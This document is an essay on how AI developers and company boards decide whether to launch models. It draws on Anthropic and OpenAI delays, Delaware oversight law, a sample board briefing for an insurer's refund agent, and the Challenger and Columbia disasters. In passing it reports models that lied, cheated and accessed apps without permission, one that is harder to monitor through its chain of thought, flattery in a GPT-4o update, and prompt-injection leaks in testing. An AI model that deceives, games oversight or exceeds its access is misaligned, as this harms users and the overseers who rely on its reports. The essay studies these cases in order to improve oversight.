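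The delay gives Anthropic's researchers six more weeks, until about 11 January, to improve the safeguards. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with their progress by then. This is a no-go with a review date rather than a hold, because the company already had evidence that a safeguard fell short.

The default is sensible because the model stays off the market until Anthropic is satisfied. But when describing the standard, Amodei didn't specify what would count as meeting it, so an outsider could not tell in January whether the classifiers had met the standard or the company had lowered it. A fixed date also creates pressure to launch once salespeople and customers start planning around it.

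Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Keeping a model from the public often has little effect on how much the developer uses it, so a delay that covers only customers does little about the risks of internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

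The essay announced other changes too. Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company, with access to its models similar to an employee's. These outside evaluators could make the January review more credible if Anthropic lets them publish their own view of the classifiers.

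### Commercial reasons for delay

A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is, and some people suspect that this is the purpose. Jackson expected the same suspicion about GPT-6.1 Astra. He replied that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors had been reacting badly to news of unsafe models, so OpenAI had little reason to expect the announcement to please them. The news came out the day before the company's annual developer event.

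Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers still had new models to use (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have been much more expensive, and OpenAI launched that model despite its Critical rating.

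People had a similar debate about why Anthropic held back its first Mythos model from general release in April 2026. Bau (2026) saw this as idealism, because Anthropic was giving up revenue while competing fiercely with OpenAI. But Anthropic had also described the model as very expensive to run, and wanted to make it more efficient before a general release. Both explanations could be true, since a company finds it easier to be cautious about a model that it can't yet sell cheaply.

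Others point to Anthropic's plans to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown on 4 June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. The timing suggests a possible commercial motive but doesn't prove one. A company about to sell shares might want publicity for its technology, but it also has good reason to avoid a disaster and to warn investors about the risk of one.

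In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their different choices are evidence against the simple theory that a pause reliably helps a share sale. If it did, Anthropic would have had the same reason to announce one then, but it waited until November.

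Companies probably had mixed motives in most of these cases, but a delay protects the public while it lasts, whatever the reason. The motive matters more for predicting when the delay will end. A company waiting for a safeguard should launch when the safeguard passes its test, while one waiting for costs to fall or for a better moment to sell may launch with the safety problem unsolved. Outsiders could tell the difference if the company published the test in advance.

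### Decisions that outsiders don't see

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and they choose which tests to publish and which disputes to mention. Their accounts are most credible where they make the company look bad, as when OpenAI admitted that testers had doubts about GPT-4o or Anthropic published Apollo's advice. Claims that a new model behaves better deserve less weight until someone outside the company has checked them, as the UK institute's results for GPT-6 Astra show.

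Some refusals to launch become public only by accident. One unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, is known only because it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* attributes the story to the Financial Times, whose sources said employees and investors were worried about children and about users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI wanted long-term research on such effects first, so the decision was a hold with no end date.

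Launches approved despite doubts are even harder to see. If an executive overrules a worried tester and nothing goes wrong, neither of them has much reason to tell the public. The Indian test of GPT-4 stayed out of the news for well over a year, until a former employee spoke up, and the first official response was a denial. If the GPT-4o update had been slightly less flattering, OpenAI might never have published its testers' doubts.

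This makes it impossible to calculate how often a serious doubt stops a launch. The public cases include several refusals and delays, but companies can gain from announcing those, and they can easily keep quiet about launches that went ahead over an objection. The cases also reveal very little about Google, Meta or xAI. They do show that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a model's behavior, even without a regulator's order. Judging whether developers do this reliably would require knowing which objections leadership heard and rejected, and usually only the company has a record of those.

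## What should a board be told before a launch?

Management can put a launch before the board to have the directors decide, to have them challenge a decision that management will make, or to inform them afterwards. Directors need to know which it is. If they think a request for their decision is only background information, they may approve a launch by saying nothing.

The board should make the launch decision itself if the launch could cause severe, irreversible harm, as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities could. It should also make the decision if executives want to waive a criterion meant to prevent severe harm or overrule their own safety advisers.

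Directors need only challenge the launch, leaving the decision to management, when the launch is reversible but the system is the company's first of its kind, has failed a blocking criterion in some form, or has divided the reviewers. Management must answer the directors' questions before the system goes live. For routine updates within limits the board has already accepted, a quarterly summary is enough, but directors should be told immediately about a waiver, a missed condition or a serious incident.

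A company should not send every launch to its board, but when the board delegates a launch, it should specify which changes would bring the decision back to it. Directors meet only a few times a year, and a board that has to approve everything will soon do so out of habit. Permanently delegating a decision is also risky. According to stockholders who later sued, Boeing's directors approved the development of the 737 MAX airliner in August 2011 and let the chief executive decide its final specifications without returning to the board. Boeing then added flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

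### What US company law requires

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine the duties of their directors. Under the Caremark case of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about serious risks, and then monitor it. They can be personally liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one but consciously ignore what they learn from it.

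The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products led to three deaths. Stockholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers gave the board some favourable information but not the reports that contradicted it. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that compliance did not show that the board itself had a monitoring system. The court also thought that letting managers choose whether to report on a "mission critical" risk would make the duty a "chimera", as JD Supra reports.

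*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) followed the same reasoning and ruled that stockholders could sue the directors over their oversight of aircraft safety. On the stockholders' account, no board committee was responsible for safety, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. Slides that called safety an "enduring value" didn't count as oversight. After the first crash, the chief executive sent updates when he chose to and repeatedly assured the directors that the plane was safe.

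Both rulings concerned whether a lawsuit could continue, so the judges assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether they were. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

The duty these cases describe is narrow. Directors don't have to know everything, and a disaster doesn't prove that they failed. A plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, which is why judges call this one of the hardest claims in company law to win. Zurn also stressed that the failings listed in Marchand are not a checklist, and that boards have wide freedom to design their own systems. These rulings don't require a board to approve each product launch.

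How far the duty covers AI depends on the company. The safety of frontier models seems as central to a developer that sells little else as food safety was to Blue Bell. But the judges also relied on regulators' oversight of food and aircraft, and AI developers face fewer outside rules. For an insurer, one customer-service mailbox is probably not mission critical, although protecting customers' data may be.

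The Boeing ruling also shows how a board's records can affect a later lawsuit. The stockholders had obtained more than 44,100 internal documents before they sued, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that any evidence missing from them that would have helped the directors did not exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommends that boards document their oversight in a form they can show to stockholders. If directors question a launch, the minutes should record the questions and the answers.

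### How boards oversee AI now

Boards discuss AI more than they used to, but many directors doubt that they know enough about it. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) received answers from more than 200 of its members for its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), and more than 62 percent of directors reported setting aside time for AI at full board meetings. Fewer discuss it at every meeting. The figure in the title of Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) comes from a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, which the consultancy ran with BoardProspects in late 2025.

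Protiviti also reports that 63 percent of organisations with high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13 percent of those with low returns. It presents this as a reason for boards to pay more attention to AI, but the high returns could be what prompts the discussion, since a company that earns a lot from AI has more to discuss.

More boards pay attention to AI than have expertise in it. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 percent thought their board needed stronger AI skills. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in April 2026 that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk had risen from 12 to 83 percent in two years, but disclosure of AI expertise among their directors had reached only 2.7 percent. In the group's survey of 130 executives, 23 percent considered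 their board highly fluent in AI.

Directors may not always see gaps in their own understanding of AI. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026), based on answers from 625 leaders, found that boards were confident in their understanding of AI, but chief executives were less convinced that boards understood it. The chief executives may be right, but they also have an interest in being challenged less.

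Some directors are unhappy with the information they get. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports that boards don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategies. In NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), directors wanted risk reports that look further ahead. The survey had only 192 respondents, some of whom support boards rather than sit on them.

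PwC, Protiviti and BCG all sell companies advice on AI, so they benefit from the finding that boards need help. These figures don't show how often a board sees the evidence for a launch beforehand, but they suggest that whoever writes a briefing should assume an intelligent reader with little technical background.

### A public example

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on launch day, is a good example of how to structure a briefing. It has seven numbered points in fewer than 1,000 words, and most open with a plain conclusion followed by the evidence. The first point is that Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, so a reader who stops there has still learned the most important fact about the model.

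The fifth point is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI gave this bad news its own number and more space than any other point, when it could have hidden the problem in a paragraph about better alignment. It put the reassuring evidence beside the bad and acknowledged that it needs ways to check a model other than reading its chain of thought.

OpenAI wrote the overview for the public, so its omissions are understandable. Directors would also need to know who made the decision, who objected and why, what alternatives the company considered, which conditions had deadlines, and what would make the company withdraw the model.

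The board would also need more numbers. Four of the seven points describe Astra as more robust, better aligned or safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an improvement on an earlier model doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI reports in the overview that Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection. Directors would find it more useful to know that about 1 attack in 480 still worked in the company's own tests.

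The evidence should also have a date and a version number. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Such corrections are normal, and OpenAI was right to publish this one, but directors can't tell whether a correction affects their decision unless they know which results they relied on.

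### A briefing for the refund agent

Suppose that after finding the two leaks, the insurer's testers switch off attachments and send the agent 3,000 new emails with attacks written into the text. None causes a leak or a fraudulent refund. Management could then send the board's risk committee this page.

| Refund agent | Briefing for the risk committee, 24 February |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | We ask the committee to challenge our plan to launch on 1 March. The heads of customer service and risk will decide after answering the committee's questions. |
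| Recommendation | Conditional approval, with attachments switched off. |
| Criterion not met | No disclosure of customer data. With attachments on, the agent leaked another customer's details in 2 of 400 attacks. With attachments off, it leaked nothing in 3,000. |
| Conditions | Staff rehearse switching the agent off (head of the customer-service team, 28 February, or no launch). The audit log is complete (head of data systems, 24 March, or refunds stop on 31 March). Attachments stay off until a repaired filter passes 2,995 new tests (lead engineer, 16 May). Permission to run without attachments ends on 30 May. |
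| Residual risk | Up to a 12% chance of at least one leak by 30 May, if we receive 10 attacks a week. A serious breach could cost $1.5 million. The agent can't pay more than $500 in one refund. |
| Expected benefit | $16,000 a week, or $208,000 by 30 May. |
| Objection | "We wrote all 3,000 attacks ourselves, from 60 templates. Fraudsters won't use our templates. I would bring in outside testers before we launch." (Lead security tester) |
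| Our reply | Outside testing would take four weeks. We think we can detect a leak and switch the agent off quickly enough to launch without it. |
| Alternatives | Use outside testers first: $64,000 in lost savings, plus their fee. Wait for the filter: about $174,000 if it takes until 16 May. Launch with attachments on: $4,000 a week more in savings, but this needs a waiver. |
| What would reverse the decision | One confirmed leak or fraudulent refund: staff switch the agent off at once. A new model from the supplier: we repeat the tests before using it. An average of 12 or more attacks a week over a month: we review the approval. |
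| Evidence | Agent version 1.4, tests completed 19 February. |

Management asks the directors to challenge the launch decision, but they don't need to make it themselves because the insurer can switch this agent off within minutes. Informing them afterwards would be too late, because this is the company's first agent that can pay out money, it has a known flaw, and a reviewer has objected. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) advises boards to expect management to define when a person must approve or override what an AI system does. The committee might ask why the limit for payments without approval is 500 dollars rather than 100.

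The recommendation comes second so that directors can read everything after it as a reason for or against it. The unmet criterion comes before the savings. After the second 737 MAX crash, a Boeing director recalled in an email that Medtronic, a medical device maker, had begun its board meetings with product safety, before discussing financial results. A launch briefing can follow the same order.

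The page also leaves out the agent's overall pass rate of 97 percent, because that figure could reassure a director about a leak it hardly measures. It includes the results with attachments off because they justify calling this a conditional approval. With attachments off, the agent has passed enough tests to meet the insurer's limit of one leak in 1,000 attacks.

The page lists each condition with its owner, its deadline and the consequence of missing it. The project team can keep the full table, which includes ticket numbers and verifiers.

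The residual risk takes some arithmetic. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 clean tests rule out leak rates above about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Ten attacks a week for the 13 weeks to 30 May makes 130 attacks, so if the true rate were right at the limit, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{130} \approx 0.12$$

If every such leak became a breach costing 1.5 million dollars, the expected loss would be about 180,000 dollars, slightly less than the savings. The real loss is likely to be much smaller, since the true rate is probably below the limit and most leaks would expose only one customer. But on the pessimistic assumptions the recommendation is only just right, and a board told only that there was "low residual risk" would not know that.

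It also explains the trigger of 12 attacks a week. At that rate, the pessimistic loss would exceed the savings, so management should review the approval. A trigger is most useful when it is based on the assumption on which the decision depends.

The objection is in the tester's own words because a summary by the people who want the launch would probably soften it. "Security staff suggested further testing" would be accurate but would omit the reason, that all 3,000 attacks came from only 60 templates. If the tester is right, the 12 percent figure is too low. Outside testing would cost 64,000 dollars in lost savings, about a third of the pessimistic loss, so a committee could reasonably side with the tester and ask for a hold. Management has given the committee the information it needs to do so, which is a fair sign that the briefing is honest.

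The alternatives have prices for the same reason. Without priced alternatives, directors can only accept or reject the plan, and rejecting it may look like opposing the whole project. With the prices, they can also see that leaving attachments on would earn only 4,000 dollars more a week, too little to justify a known leak.

### Versions for executives and auditors

Executives need more detail than the committee because they have to run the agent, and auditors need more because they have to check how management reached its decision, but all three should be given the same conclusion.

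| Part | Executives' version | Auditors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Conditional approval, with attachments switched off | Conditional approval, with attachments switched off |
| The two leaks | What went wrong, and the engineers' plan for the filter | Both emails, the agent's replies, and the results of every test run |
| Residual risk | The 12% figure, and the staff needed to watch for attacks | The calculation, and who estimated 10 attacks a week and how |
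| Conditions | Tickets, budget, and staff on call to take over the mailbox | Proof of completion, and the original dates beside any new ones |
| Objection | The tester's words, and a quote from an outside testing firm | The tester's signed statement, and management's dated reply |

The easiest way to keep the versions consistent is to write the auditors' version first and shorten it for the other readers. The recommendation, the unmet criterion and the objection should have the same wording in all three. If an executive asks for a milder description of the leaks in the board's version, the auditors' version should change too, and its writer would have to defend the milder wording against the test results.

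The tester who objected should read the committee's page before it goes to the board. This takes a few minutes, and the tester is the person most likely to notice if someone has left out unfavorable information.

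## How do warnings get lost between engineers and the board?

The insurer's tester had one advantage because the directors would read the objection in the tester's own words. Most warnings pass through several managers first. Two space shuttle accidents are the best-documented examples of how warnings can get lost on the way, because official investigators collected the documents and questioned the people involved.

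### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and since 1982 NASA had classed them as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warnings about the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's boosters. In July 1985, after a flight returned with a badly eroded seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on later flights. This designation meant the safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy then waived the constraint six times in a row. Three officials senior to him, including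 the launch director, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. The paperwork for that review was several inches thick and didn't mention the O-ring problem.

On the afternoon before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The boosters' rubber seals would be stiff in the cold and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, the company's seal expert, compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had got past the first seal on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference that evening, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

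NASA's managers at Marshall objected, and one was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch and, by Boisjoly's account, no engineer argued for it. A senior vice president then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody replied.

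| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The seals might fail in the cold, and their managers had overruled them |
| Marshall's booster managers | The engineers' full case, followed by Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch |
| Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, but everyone now agreed |
| The shuttle programme manager | The ships that recovered the boosters were in rough seas |
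| The launch director and NASA's head of space flight | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Mulloy and his boss telephoned the programme manager late that night about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said the matter belonged at his level because it broke no launch criterion. No criterion covered the temperature of the joints, so he treated a gap in the rules as a reason not to report the problem. Nobody told the launch director either. He testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, although that is easy to say after a disaster.

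The engineers could also have made a stronger case from the data they had. Much of the argument was about two flights with damaged seals, one cold and one warm. After the accident, investigators also counted the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 66°F or above.

### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had begun to give the warning less attention before launch. Foam had hit a booster two flights earlier. At the next readiness review, managers accepted the problem by restating old assessments, and at Columbia's own review they didn't discuss it. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission's management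 team looked up the reasons for accepting the problem at the earlier review and called them "lousy".

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage from the foam strike with a computer model based on tests with much smaller pieces of foam. They presented the results on a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a busy manager could easily take to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. The slide's last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. By those figures, the piece that hit the wing was about 640 times larger than anything the model had been checked against (later analysis put it at 400 times), so the model's results meant very little.

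Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analysed the slide on his own initiative after NASA published it, and the board included much of his analysis in its report. The slide spread eleven short sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points, and it used "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings. He suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone accepts this analysis, and the slide was only part of the problem. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the management team heard a three-minute version. Recordings of the team's meetings show its leader hurrying towards the conclusion that the foam was no danger, and a clearer slide would have helped only if someone had been willing to change their mind.

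Managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it.

### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger believing that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules, but NASA's own records changed her mind (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). Under NASA's rules, a launch constraint required an extra review of a problem, and a waiver was the signed result of that review. Mulloy's six waivers followed the rules. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves judged the damage acceptable in the earlier assessments they wrote.

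According to Vaughan, the same sequence repeated for years. A booster came back with damaged seals, and engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as departures from safety norms becoming ingrained in an organisation.

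Strong words became less effective in the same way. Boisjoly had warned of a "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, but at NASA that was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. Reports also got shorter as they moved up. Arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because senior people don't learn how serious a problem is even though nobody is hiding it.

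Others put more blame on individuals. The Presidential Commission wrote that as the joint problems got worse, NASA played them down in briefings, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to please a major customer. Daniel Little's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) supports this with the memoir of Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars.

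Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but points out that people can follow every rule and still act badly. Vaughan also had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is much harsher, arguing that calling the launch a "mistake" hides the responsibility of those who chose it, and that obeying the reporting rules is no excuse when lives are at stake.

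The Columbia board's report echoed Vaughan's findings, but it is not independent support for them, because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote one of the report's chapters.

Vaughan's theory explains the years of waivers well, but it is less convincing about the last night, when the engineers recognised the danger and managers with a contract to protect overruled them. An organisation can guard against slow drift by comparing each waiver with the original requirement instead of the previous waiver, and by counting how many it has granted. By 2003, NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most critical category, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. To guard against commercial pressure, engineers need a way to reach someone who does not depend on the contract.

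An AI company could drift in the same way. If the insurer waived its rule on leaks for three releases and no customer complained, the fourth waiver would feel routine, even though three releases without complaints are weak evidence about a rare leak.

### Optimistic status reports

Warnings also get lost in ordinary software projects, on a smaller scale. Snow, Keil and Wallace studied 56 experienced project managers in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007) and found that they biased their reports 60 percent of the time. Optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias, so at least 40 percent of reports made the project look better than it was.

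The effect can build up. Suppose a warning passes through three managers, and each has a 40 percent chance of softening it. The chance that it arrives unsoftened is

$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22$$

This is only an illustration, since managers influence one another and some make a warning sound worse. But it shows why a board several levels above the engineers may hear very little bad news even if each manager distorts it only a little.

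People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they aren't to blame for it. Psychologists call this the mum effect, and *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* lists it among the reasons project managers gloss over problems. In the original experiment, Rosen and Tesser (1970) had participants take a telephone message for someone else, and the participants were more willing to say what it was about when the news was good.

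Managers who hear no warnings get a false picture, because large projects seldom fail suddenly. In *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Mark Keil and three colleagues reviewed 14 of their own studies and concluded that complex IT projects fail "one day at a time", usually after many warning signs. They cite HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which barely worked when it opened in October 2013, months after private consultants had warned officials of the risks.

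### Words and colours

A warning can also reach the board intact and still mean different things to different readers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. He later wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had in mind chances ranging from 20% to 80%.

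More recent experiments have found the same problem. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from a United Nations climate report, in which phrases like "very likely" have official definitions. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. A board may therefore overestimate the risk of a serious leak when engineers call it "very unlikely" and underestimate the risk when they call it "very likely".

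Many organisations replace the words with a risk matrix, a grid that rates each hazard by its likelihood and severity. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) proved that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the insurer rates a hazard "low" if its probability is under 50 percent and its cost is under 500,000 dollars, "medium" if only one of these is true, and "high" if neither is.

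| Hazard | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| B | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Hazard A has more than twice the expected loss of either of the others and gets the lowest rating. Different cut-offs would not solve this. If $p$ is the probability and $c$ the cost, hazards with the same expected loss $k$ lie on a curve:

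$$p \times c = k$$

The borders between ratings are straight lines, so they can't follow a curve of equal expected loss. A hazard that would cost 450,000 dollars and has a probability just below 50 percent has an expected loss of about 220,000 dollars. A hazard that would cost 50,000 dollars and has a probability just above 50 percent has an expected loss of about 26,000 dollars, but it gets the higher rating. A finer grid reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

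Cox showed that the errors in risk matrices are worst when the likely hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. A matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Many AI systems fit this pattern because they often give clumsy answers and occasionally cause a disaster. A rough probability range, such as "between 1 and 10 percent", lets a director estimate the loss while acknowledging, as people who use matrices fairly point out, that nobody knows the exact probability of a new kind of failure.

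### Bard and OpenAI's board

Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Grant and Weise (2023) reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, published in The New York Times, that two of the company's reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready. According to two people familiar with the process, Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and made the risks sound less severe.

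Gennai gave a different account, saying that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release Bard because it was an experiment. Gennai also reported correcting inaccurate assumptions and adding further risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates.

Outsiders would need both versions of the document to settle this. But even by Gennai's account, the people who had studied the risks most closely had no formal way to say "no-go". Calling a launch an experiment may justify a looser criterion, but it doesn't make the reviewers' opinion less useful.

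The second dispute is about what OpenAI's directors knew before they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

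Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, replied that a law firm's review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and a fellow director, Larry Summers, also wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an already available model. That reasonably explains why management saw the launch as minor, although it turned out to be the most important in the company's history. It doesn't address Toner's complaint that the board was not told.

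Another episode shows that a director can check what management says with little technical knowledge, by asking for the signed approval. In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (The Wall Street Journal), Hagey (2025) reported that Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

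### Do the usual remedies work?

#### Numbers beside words

Putting numbers next to probability words has the best experimental support. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on phrases that US intelligence agencies use. When readers saw only the phrase, their interpretation matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time. When the range appeared beside it, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the match rose to 66 percent. Putting the definitions in a separate table that readers had to open made little difference, so a glossary at the back of a board paper probably won't help much.

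The number also has to come from evidence, because a made-up number looks as if someone measured it and so may be worse than a vague word. According to Allinson, NASA's risk assessors first chose a word and then converted it to a number, so that "remote" became 1 in 100,000. NASA's management gave that figure for the chance of losing a shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, estimated about 1 in 100 from past performance. Over the whole program, two shuttles were lost in 135 flights.

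#### An independent reviewer

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's top official. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this had not worked as intended. The head lacked direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's wing but said little.

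The board contrasted this with organisations whose reviewers have their own money and authority. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, is not responsible for cost or schedule. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These figures suggest that independent review helps, but they came from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups may have flown different rockets. None of these reviewers reported to a company's board of directors, so the evidence supports independent funding and authority more than any particular reporting line.

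An outside reviewer can also make people more secretive. Carrier Management (2014) describes a study of state government managers who reported to an IT oversight board. In several cases, using an audit team led to more distrust and deception in the unit under review. A board that appoints its own reviewer should therefore let that person see the test results directly, because a reviewer who depends on the project team's summaries gets the same filtered information as everyone else.

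#### Written dissent

Written objections can still get lost. Boisjoly wrote his memo months before Challenger's last flight, and engineers' emails about Columbia's wing never reached the management team. When McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation, another manager signed it, and the document NASA received did not mention the refusal. Written dissent is useful when the rules require that it accompany the recommendation and that the approver answer it.

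In the Navy's reactor programme, if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must examine it critically themselves. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, but a real dissenter seems to be better. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups thought of more and better solutions when one member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This is a reason to bring the tester who objected to the launch to the board meeting, rather than ask an executive to present the other side.

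#### Making the team prove readiness

Thiokol's head of engineering testified that the company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but on the evening before the Challenger launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the change until days later. Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved it, because a proof that the cold would make all the booster joints fail would have been wrong: only one did. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in 2025, when they thought an update to GPT-4o was slightly off but had no test to show it.

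The evidence for this remedy comes from cases, as no experiment has tested it. In 2009, NASA rightly put the burden of proof on the case for launching when it held a shuttle until engineers could make a sound case for its flow-control valves. A strict rule wouldn't stop every launch, because the team only has to meet a standard set in advance, such as 2,995 clean tests in the insurer's case, rather than prove that the system is completely safe, which nobody can do. If the conditions at launch are outside the range the team has tested, as 26°F was for the O-rings, the team hasn't met the standard yet, and the person who notices can justify a hold without predicting a disaster.

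## What can an auditor check about a launch decision?

Suppose the insurer launched its refund agent on 1 March with attachments switched off, and switched them on in May. An auditor reviewing both decisions in June can ask whether people followed the insurer's procedure, or whether the evidence available at the time justified the decisions.

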